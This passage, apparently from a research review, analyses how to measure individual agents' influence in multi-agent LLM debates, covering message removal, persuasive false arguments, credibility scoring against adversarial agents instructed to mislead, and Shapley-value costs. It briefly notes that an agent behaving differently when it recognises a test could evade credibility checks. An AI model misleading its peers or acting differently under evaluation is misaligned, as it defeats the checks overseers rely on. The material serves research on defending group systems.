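When the sender was wrong, removing its message raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on MuSiQue and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains are modest because many wrong messages do no damage. On BIRD, only 11 of the 92 wrong messages turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 75 cases, the receiver was wrong with or without the message.

Removing a correct message hurts performance more. Gong and colleagues report losses ranging from 20.7 points on BIRD to 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Their results for all questions imply a loss of about 18.9 points on MuSiQue.

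An operator who doesn't know which messages are wrong needs a detector. Its precision, $\pi$, is the share of flagged messages that are actually wrong. If removal gains $g$ points when the message is wrong and costs $c$ when it is right, removing flagged messages breaks even when

$$\pi g = (1-\pi)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

For BIRD, this gives 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%. The formula assumes that flagged messages that are right have the same average effect as other right messages, and likewise for wrong ones. The table compares the break-even point with the performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detector in the study.

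| Benchmark | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 66% | 91.8% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 81.1% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 94% | 35.0% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

Accuracy rose where the detector exceeded the break-even point and fell where it didn't, as the formula predicts. But these figures have margins of error of about seven or eight points. Merely rerunning the same receiver on the flagged BIRD questions raised accuracy to 44.7%, so much of the gain on BIRD may have come from the second attempt.

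Detecting wrong answers is also slightly different from detecting harmful messages, because a message with a wrong answer can still help the receiver. On the MuSiQue questions, Kimi-k2.6 sent 87 messages with a wrong answer, and on average they raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points. They lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a message with a wrong answer helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. To decide whether removing a message will help, the operator also has to know what the receiver would answer without it.

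### The label and the track record

A persuasive agent might gain influence from how the prompt describes it. Gong and colleagues tested this by taking the same wrong HotpotQA messages and attributing them to a teammate, to an unverified tool, or to no source. In a fourth version, they kept the teammate label but told the receiver to prioritize the evidence. The table shows how many right answers each version overturned.

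| Receiver | Teammate | Unverified tool | No source | Evidence first | Message hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (64 cases) | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (64) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi-k2.6 (70) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

None of the differences between the four visible versions was statistically detectable. The message mattered much more than its label.

Batra and colleagues, however, found that some descriptions matter. They showed a receiver its own previous response and one disagreeing peer's reply. They described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows the resulting shifts in the adoption margin, in logits.

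| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to strong track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Member of the public to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

In all three models, an agent's track record affected its influence more than its status did. An agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

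Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. First, "teammate" and "unverified tool" name a kind of source, whereas a track record gives specific information about how often the source is right. Second, the studies measure different outcomes, and a shift in the margin can be real but too small to change the answer. Suppose a receiver adopts a wrong answer in 17 of 64 cases, and a label shifts the log-odds of adoption by the same amount in every case. A shift of 0.08, the status effect on Qwen, would add about one case, which a sample of this size couldn't detect. A shift of 0.56, the track-record effect, would add about eight. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many receivers are already nearly certain to adopt the wrong answer or to reject it.

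The receivers in the label test also had documents that contained the answer, so they had less reason to rely on a description of the source. The models also differed, which may matter because status alone had a large effect on Gemma. Neither study tested the other's descriptions. To find out which difference matters most, a study could give receivers both good evidence and the source's track record, then count overturned answers.

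### How often persuasion beats the truth

Another measure of harmful persuasion is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which a judge sides with a false argument. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent explains the true answer to a question in neutral terms while another argues forcefully for a false one. The judge reads both statements once and picks an answer.

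A second version gives more weight to confident decisions. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when it picks the false answer and 0 otherwise, the confidence-weighted rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i o_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The confidence score is the judge's rating, rescaled from a 1-to-5 scale, multiplied by the probability the judge gives to its preferred answer. A rescaled rating of 0.8 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence score of 0.736.

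Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three of ten questions. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the others, the weighted rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%, compared with an unweighted rate of 30%. The weighted rate is higher because the judge was more confident when it was wrong. It doesn't measure how confident the judge was overall, since halving every $c_i$ leaves it unchanged.

Neither rate measures the persuader's contribution, because the experiment has no condition without the persuader. A judge that chose at random would side with the false answer half the time, even if the argument for it had no effect. The design also gives the false side a forceful style and the true side a neutral one, so the rate doesn't isolate the effect of style. The experimenter could separate these effects by also running the judge with no arguments, and with two arguments in the same style.

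Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varied the word limit for both the true and the false argument. The weighted rate was generally lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, it rose again for some models but stayed fairly low for Phi-4, the largest. This suggests that a persuader's measured success depends on the word limit, although the study can't separate the effect of a longer false argument from that of a longer true one.

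### Persuasion by an agent that is usually right

Persuasion can also raise accuracy, particularly when the agents look for flaws in one another's reasoning. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), two reasoning models answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and debated only when their answers differed. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 78.0% to 87.5% for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. The debates changed wrong answers to right ones much more often than the reverse.

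Part of the larger gain came from having a stronger partner. The pair gained about three to five points over Qwen3 alone. There was also no reflection control.

Both models gave their wrong answers about the same confidence ratings as their right ones, yet a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. Vamosi had prompted the models to be confident, which may have made the ratings less informative.

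A simple model shows how accuracy can rise even if agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. Suppose P is right in a share $a$ of its disagreements with the group, and the group gives in with probability $s$ each time, whoever is right. The expected change in the number of right answers per disagreement is

$$as - (1-a)s = (2a-1)s.$$

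This is positive whenever P is right more than half the time. Suppose P and the group disagree on 40 questions, P is right on 25 of them, and the group always gives in. P then corrects 25 answers and makes 15 right answers wrong, as in the opening example. If the group gave in only half the time, P would correct 12.5 answers and make 7.5 wrong on average. Greater persuasiveness therefore increases both P's contribution and the number of right answers it makes wrong, even if P's own answers stay the same.

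### Weighting agents by their past contributions

A group that answers many questions could learn which agents to trust. In the system that Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose, each agent starts with a credibility score such as 0.5. The system gives more weight to answers from agents with higher scores, either through a formula or by showing the scores to a trusted model that writes the final answer. After each question, the group receives a reward $r_t$ between −1 and 1, and agent $i$'s score changes to

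$$C_t^{(i)} = C_{t-1}^{(i)}\left(1 + \eta\,\phi_t^{(i)}\,r_t\right),$$

where $\phi_t^{(i)}$ is the agent's estimated contribution and $\eta$ controls how quickly the scores change.

Each agent's contribution is a Shapley value only when the agents don't communicate, because the system can then combine any subset of their existing answers without running the agents again. When they do communicate, the system has a language model read the messages and estimate each agent's contribution. This takes less computation than rerunning the debate, but language models have been unreliable at predicting how a group would perform without some of its agents.

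The published rule also mishandles signed contributions, because the Shapley value already includes the sign of the reward and multiplying by $r_t$ applies it a second time. Suppose A is right, B and C give the same wrong answer, and the majority vote earns a reward of −1. If a tie or an empty group earns 0, the Shapley values are +2/3 for A and −5/6 each for B and C. With $\eta = 0.3$ and starting scores of 0.5, the rule lowers A's score to 0.40 and raises B's and C's to 0.625. Leaving out $r_t$ would raise A's score to 0.60 and lower the other two to 0.375.

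Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe the contribution score $\phi$ as the size of an agent's impact on the output. If the score is never negative, the rule penalises the agents with the most influence on a wrong answer, but it also penalises every other agent that contributed. Whether $\phi$ measures influence or signed contribution therefore affects which agents the group learns to trust.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversarial, with instructions to mislead the group. On school mathematics, adding credibility scores to the system raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B agents that exchanged messages over randomly chosen links. For Llama-3.2-3B agents in a chain ordered by credibility, accuracy rose from 23% to 43%. However, Mistral-7B agents in the chain lost 7 points on research questions.

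The agents never see their scores, which is meant to stop them from manipulating the scoring. The track-record results suggest another reason to hide the scores. An agent whose peers could see its strong record would gain influence over their answers as well as extra weight in the final decision.

Credibility scores, like any average, can hide the questions on which an agent does harm. Under a rule that rewards positive contributions, P would gain credibility over the 100 questions because it rescues more answers than it spoils. Giving it more weight might make its wrong answers harder to overrule. If P's mistakes are concentrated in one subject, separate scores for each subject could prevent this, but each score would be based on fewer questions.

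### When most agents are wrong

Ebrahimi and colleagues scored the group's final answers with GPT-4o mini, an outside model stronger than the agents. It was not one of the voters, so the adversarial majority couldn't simply outvote it. Without an outside judge or known answers, credibility has to be estimated from agreement between the agents, which alone may not show which side is right.

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and three are right only 20% of the time, with independent errors. Two agents of the same kind agree on 68% of questions, and two of different kinds agree on 32%. These rates would be the same if the two agents were right 20% of the time and the other three 80%. With enough questions, the agreement rates would therefore separate the agents into two groups, but they wouldn't show which group is more accurate. A system that assumed the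 majority was right would raise the scores of the three unreliable agents.

Questions with more options provide a clue to the right answer if the wrong agents don't coordinate. Suppose there are four options, two agents always choose the right one, and three choose independently and at random among the wrong ones. The right answer then has the most votes 22% of the time, ties for the lead 67% of the time and loses 11% of the time. Over many questions, the two reliable agents also stand out because they always agree with each other. The clue disappears if the wrong agents share a misconception or copy one another's mistakes. The best place to look for it is therefore in the opening answers, before the agents exchange messages.

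Testing the agents on a few questions with known answers can show which camp to trust. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 94% chance of getting at least three of five such questions right, compared with 6% for an agent that is right 20% of the time. This works only if the agents are as reliable on the other questions as they are on the test questions. An agent that is usually right but wrong about one subject could easily pass, as could one that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

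Even when the correct answers aren't known, measuring influence can show where to look for harm. In the opening example, P changes 45 of the group's 100 answers, including all 15 that it spoils. A person or reliable tool that can check only a limited number of answers would find all the harm P does by checking those 45.

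## What changes as agents are added

Scoring each agent's contribution takes more reruns in a larger debate. Each agent also usually has a smaller effect on the answer, so measuring that effect takes more questions.

### Runs and tokens

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every non-empty coalition, and $n$ agents form $2^n - 1$ of them. That means 7 scores for three agents, 31 for five, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. LOO needs only $n+1$ scores, or 21 for twenty agents.

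The runs also get longer, because every agent reads every other agent's replies. Cui and colleagues give formulas for the number of tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Let $T$ be the number of rounds including the opening answers, $Q$ the length of the question prompt and $R$ the average length of a reply. A debate between $n$ agents then takes

$$n\,\bigl[Q + R(n-1)(T-1) + RT\bigr]$$

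tokens. The middle term is what each agent reads from its peers, and the last is what it writes. Rerunning the debate without one agent takes

$$(n-1)\bigl[Q + R(n-2)(T-1) + RT\bigr].$$

In a simulated removal, each remaining agent reads an extra instruction of $C$ tokens and writes one more reply, which adds $(n-1)(C+R)$.

The last two formulas give the number of tokens needed to score one agent. Scoring all of them takes $n$ times as many, so the total grows roughly as $n^3$ for reruns and $n^2$ for simulated removals. The table shows the tokens per question when $Q = 100$, $R = 200$, $T = 3$ and $C = 30$. The LOO and simulated figures exclude the original debate.

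| Agents | One debate | LOO reruns, all agents | Simulated removals, all agents | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,500 | 6,600 | 1,380 | 13,200 |
| 5 | 11,500 | 38,000 | 4,600 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 43,000 | 351,000 | 20,700 | 12.8 million |
| 20 | 166,000 | 3.0 million | 87,400 | 47.2 billion |

These formulas count each piece of text once, when an agent first reads or writes it. This exaggerates the saving from simulated removal, because an agent can only disregard a peer if the whole debate is in its prompt. With five agents, each call includes 2,300 tokens of earlier text and 230 tokens for the new instruction and reply. If we count all the text in every call, one simulated removal takes 10,120 tokens and one rerun takes 13,200, so the saving drops from 88% to 23%. The saving in money may be larger, because providers often charge less for text that a model has recently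 processed, but simulated scores are also less accurate than scores from reruns.

Lu and colleagues compared the token use of LOO and exact Shapley values in teams of four to six agents. When they removed agents, Shapley took 2.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens as LOO. The ratio of runs was higher, but many of the extra runs involved small coalitions, which use fewer tokens. When they replaced the agents' models instead, every team kept its full size, and the token ratio rose to between 5.3 and 11.9. The highest ratio came from the office tasks, where the replacement model used more tokens but cost less per token, so the ratio in dollars was 5.3.

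The ratio rises steeply as agents are added. In the table, when LOO includes the original debate, exact Shapley values take 2.4 times as much computation as LOO for five agents, 32 times as much for ten, and about 15,000 times as much for twenty.

### Sampling the joining orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the agents could join, so an experimenter can estimate it from a random sample of orders:

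1. Shuffle the agents.
2. Run the debate with the first agent alone, then with the first two, and so on up to the full group.
3. Credit each agent with the change in the score when it joined.
4. Repeat this for $M$ shuffles and average each agent's credits.

The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the agent's credit across orders. In the earlier example with agents A, B and C, A's credits have a standard deviation of 0.149. A hundred orders would give a standard error of 0.015, and halving that error would take four hundred.

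A more general guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, because an agent can change accuracy by at most 1 in either direction. All $n$ estimates lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For twenty agents, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 1,337 orders and about 27,000 runs, far fewer than the million coalitions. For ten agents it gives 1,199 orders, and scoring all 1,023 coalitions would take fewer runs. Both calculations assume that one run gives a coalition's exact score.

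*MeClear* (2026) applies order sampling to the stored memories of a single agent. It also treats the measured scores as exact, so that the only error left to analyze comes from sampling the orders. Its analysis uses the fact that the credits along one order always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, since each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The estimated shares therefore have the right total even after a single order, so checking the total can't show whether the individual shares are accurate.

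*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled and exact Shapley values. The researchers simulated economies and financial markets with four agents acting over five time steps, and treated each of the 20 actions as a player. The cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 when they are proportional, ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 with ten samples and exceeded 0.99 with a thousand.

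High similarity can hide errors in small values. If the true shares are 0.30, 0.02 and −0.01, and the estimates are 0.30, −0.01 and 0.02, the similarity is still 0.99, even though two of the estimates have the wrong sign. Tang and colleagues also replayed some recorded actions and replaced the rest with preset safe actions. In a debate, the agents have to write new replies for each coalition, which takes more computation and adds noise.

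According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents stably. This is plausible when the coalition scores are precise. If credits vary as much as A's do, it takes about 430 orders to distinguish two agents whose shares differ by 0.02. If each score is a single right or wrong answer, the standard deviation of the credits may be closer to 0.6, and the same comparison would then take about 6,900 orders.

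### Coalitions that need no run

Xia and colleagues use the structure of a workflow to avoid running some coalitions. Their method, DAG-Shapley, is named after the directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops) that describes which agent passes work to which. In their stock-trading team, a coalition can trade only if it contains the trader, at least one of the three analysts and at least one of the three outlook agents that connect the analysts to the trader. There are 7 possible sets of analysts and 7 of outlook agents, so only 49 of the 128 coalitions need to be run. The rest are given a value of zero.

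They also reuse outputs. An analyst's report doesn't depend on which other agents take part, so each analyst writes only once. Each outlook agent writes once for each of the 7 sets of analysts, and the trader decides once for each of the 49 coalitions. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 model calls. Without reuse, running every coalition would take 448 calls, or 217 if the coalitions that can't trade were skipped.

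Reusing an agent's output across coalitions assumes that the agent always gives the same output for the same input. If outputs vary, as they can even at temperature zero, the setting Xia and colleagues used, one unrepresentative report from an analyst affects all 28 coalitions that contain that analyst.

Neither shortcut helps much in a debate. Every non-empty group of agents can produce an answer, so there are no coalitions to skip. The experimenter can reuse the opening answers, but in later rounds each agent's prompt contains the other participants' replies, so those rounds have to be rerun for each coalition. With five agents and three rounds, scoring all 31 coalitions takes 165 replies instead of 240. For three-round debates, the reduction never exceeds one third for any number of agents.

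Identical agents offer a bigger saving. If a group contains five copies each of two models, and the order of replies has no effect, a coalition's expected score depends only on how many copies of each model it includes. That leaves 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 distinct, non-empty coalitions to score instead of 1,023.

### Smaller shares and rarer deciding votes

Shapley shares add up to the group's gain over the baseline, so the average share is that gain divided by the number of agents, $n$. Suppose random guessing is 25% accurate and a debate raises accuracy to 75%. The average share is then 16.7 points with three agents, 10 with five, 5 with ten and 2.5 with twenty. A larger group may be more accurate, but the gain cannot exceed 75 points, so the average share eventually falls as agents are added.

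LOO scores have no fixed total, and how fast they fall depends on the vote. With an odd number of agents and two possible answers, one vote decides the result when the other $n-1$ votes split evenly. If each of the others is right with probability $q$, independently, the chance of this is

$$\binom{n-1}{\frac{n-1}{2}}\,\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]^{(n-1)/2}.$$

| Agents | Deciding vote, $q = 0.5$ | Deciding vote, $q = 0.7$ | LOO score, $q = 0.7$ |
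|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.265 | 5.3 points |
| 11 | 0.246 | 0.103 | 2.1 points |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.00001 | under 0.001 points |

The last column is for an agent that is also right 70% of the time, in a group that settles ties by tossing a coin. Removing the agent matters only when the others tie, and its answer is then 20 percentage points more accurate than the coin. The chance of a deciding vote falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the others are right half the time, but much faster when they are usually right, so every agent in a large and accurate group may have a LOO score near zero.

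Copying changes this, because the votes are no longer independent. Suppose that in a group of 101 agents with $q = 0.5$, twenty agents always copy A. A's answer then accounts for 21 votes and decides the result about 98% of the time instead of 8%. The average contribution may still shrink as the group grows, but an agent that others copy can keep a large effect. As in the smaller examples, the experimenter has to rerun the debate without A to see that effect.

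How much agents copy each other may depend on group size. Hao and colleagues tested this with 3 to 11 copies of GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Among agents that were stable under reflection, the rate of strict conformity ranged from 20.8% to 32.6%, with no steady rise or fall as groups grew. On the 60 questions where groups of every size began with a disagreement, accuracy usually improved after the exchange, but again with no steady trend across group sizes. Sixty questions are too few to detect anything but large differences between group sizes.

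### How many questions it takes

Suppose a group is right about 75% of the time with or without agent A. If the experimenter tests each version on $m$ different questions, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{m}}.$$

An interval of ±2 points requires about 3,600 questions for each version. Cui and colleagues used 200 mathematics problems, and 200 questions for each version would give an interval of ±8.5 points. They reported smaller margins, but those describe the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of questions could also have changed the result.

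Using the same questions for both versions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard whether or not A takes part. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the total, and the difference in accuracy is $\Delta$, the interval becomes

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{m}}.$$

| Share of questions that differ | Questions needed for ±2 points |
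|---|---|
| 37.5% (the two versions err independently) | 3,600 |
| 17.3% | 1,660 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 4.4% | 420 |

Two earlier results show how much $d$ can vary. Gong and colleagues removed the sender's message from GPT-4o-mini's database questions, and 17.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Hao and colleagues found such a change in only 4.4% of cases when they compared votes after peer reasoning with votes after reflection.

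Pairing doesn't remove the randomness of individual runs. Suppose a group is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. Two runs of this group would differ on 19.5% of the questions, so an experimenter would need about 1,870 questions to estimate the true difference, which is zero, to within ±2 points.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many questions if $d$ stays the same. In the token example, going from five agents to ten makes LOO use about eight times as many tokens per question. If each agent's effect also halves, the total number of tokens rises to about 32 times as many. Scoring individual messages has a similar problem. The noise in one message's credit doesn't depend on the number of agents, but a fixed budget has to cover more messages.

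Testing many agents also produces more false alarms. If twenty agents all contribute nothing, on average one of their 95% intervals will exclude zero. Wider intervals can keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but shrinking them back to their original width takes about 2.4 times as many questions.

Measuring contributions can nevertheless be more useful in a larger group. When every agent trains on the group's reward, each agent's updates also reflect random variation in the others' performance. Ben-Gal and Tong trained small Llama agents on school mathematics, with a router choosing one agent's answer for each question. With nine agents, a training signal based on removing each agent led to faster learning than the shared reward and still worked at twice the learning rate. They found no clear difference with three agents.

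### The group sizes tested so far

| Study | Setting | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Debate, one agent removed | 3–5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Teams with specialised roles, every coalition | 4–6 |
| Xia and colleagues | Trading pipeline, every workable coalition | 7 |
| Ben-Gal and Tong | Router choosing one answer | 3 and 9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mostly chains, messages resampled | 2–10 |
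| Hao and colleagues | One exchange between copies, conformity | 3–11 |

None of these researchers removed agents from a debate with more than five members. Studies of debate accuracy have used somewhat larger groups, but they disagree about whether more agents help. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one experiment in which accuracy dropped significantly between five and ten agents, and others in which it kept improving up to seven or eight. The largest group in the review's comparison had 40 agents, but they answered separately and voted instead of debating.

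In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) tests groups of three to ten agents, using a method that hides some earlier replies from them. Two of its models consistently improved with more agents, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B got worse, apparently because its outputs grew too long and its reasoning broke down.

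The length of the debate can also distort the contribution scores. Cui and colleagues truncated any prompt that exceeded the model's length limit, so in a large debate one agent's messages could push another agent's argument out of the prompt. The first agent's LOO score would then reflect both the value of its messages and the loss of the argument they displaced. An agent that helps a group of three could lower the accuracy of a group of thirty for this reason alone.

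Outside debate, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that small samples can misstate how credit is distributed in a large population. It divides credit for measures of activity on the social network Bluesky among 1,671,587 users. For one topic and one measure, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit in the full population, but 48% in samples of 100 drawn from the most visible accounts. Random samples of 100 gave the top 1% too little credit. The paper proves that a single correction factor always reconciles the two scales when the measure is a simple sum or average over users, but not in general. A majority vote isn't a simple sum or average, so there is no reason to expect that multiplying scores from a five-agent debate by a constant would give the scores for a fifty-agent debate.

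The method behind that study doesn't transfer to debates. It gradually increases every user's follower, post and reply counts from a baseline to their actual values, and credits each user with their share of the resulting change in the study's measure. This works at such a scale because the measure has a known, smooth formula. There is no such formula for a debate's accuracy, so the experimenter has to run the debate to find it.

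### Scoring subgroups

An experimenter can test far fewer combinations by treating several agents as one player. Twenty agents split into four groups of five form only 15 non-empty combinations of groups. If the debate's total gain is 50 points, the average share is 12.5 points per group, compared with 2.5 per agent, so group shares are much easier to measure.

Grouping also helps with redundancy, because removing all the copies of a model at once shows what the model adds. Experimenters might therefore group agents that share a model, a prompt or access to the same documents. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, because searching through groupings for a large effect would also find effects due to chance.

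But a group's score can hide opposite effects. If one agent adds five points and another subtracts five, the group may appear to have no effect. To measure each member's contribution, the experimenter can use the Owen value, which divides the credit among the groups and then among their members. For four groups of five, it requires 975 coalitions, compared with 1,048,575 for ordinary Shapley values. The reduction depends on the grouping. When Lu and colleagues put all the workers in one group and the orchestrator in another, the Owen values required as many coalitions as the Shapley values.

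An approach that uses fewer runs is to remove each of the four groups in turn, then test the individual members of whichever group looks most harmful or most useful. This takes 10 runs per question, including the full debate, instead of the 21 needed to test every agent. It can miss a harmful agent whose group is useful overall. Removing every pair of agents would find more of the redundant ones, but twenty agents form 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own run.
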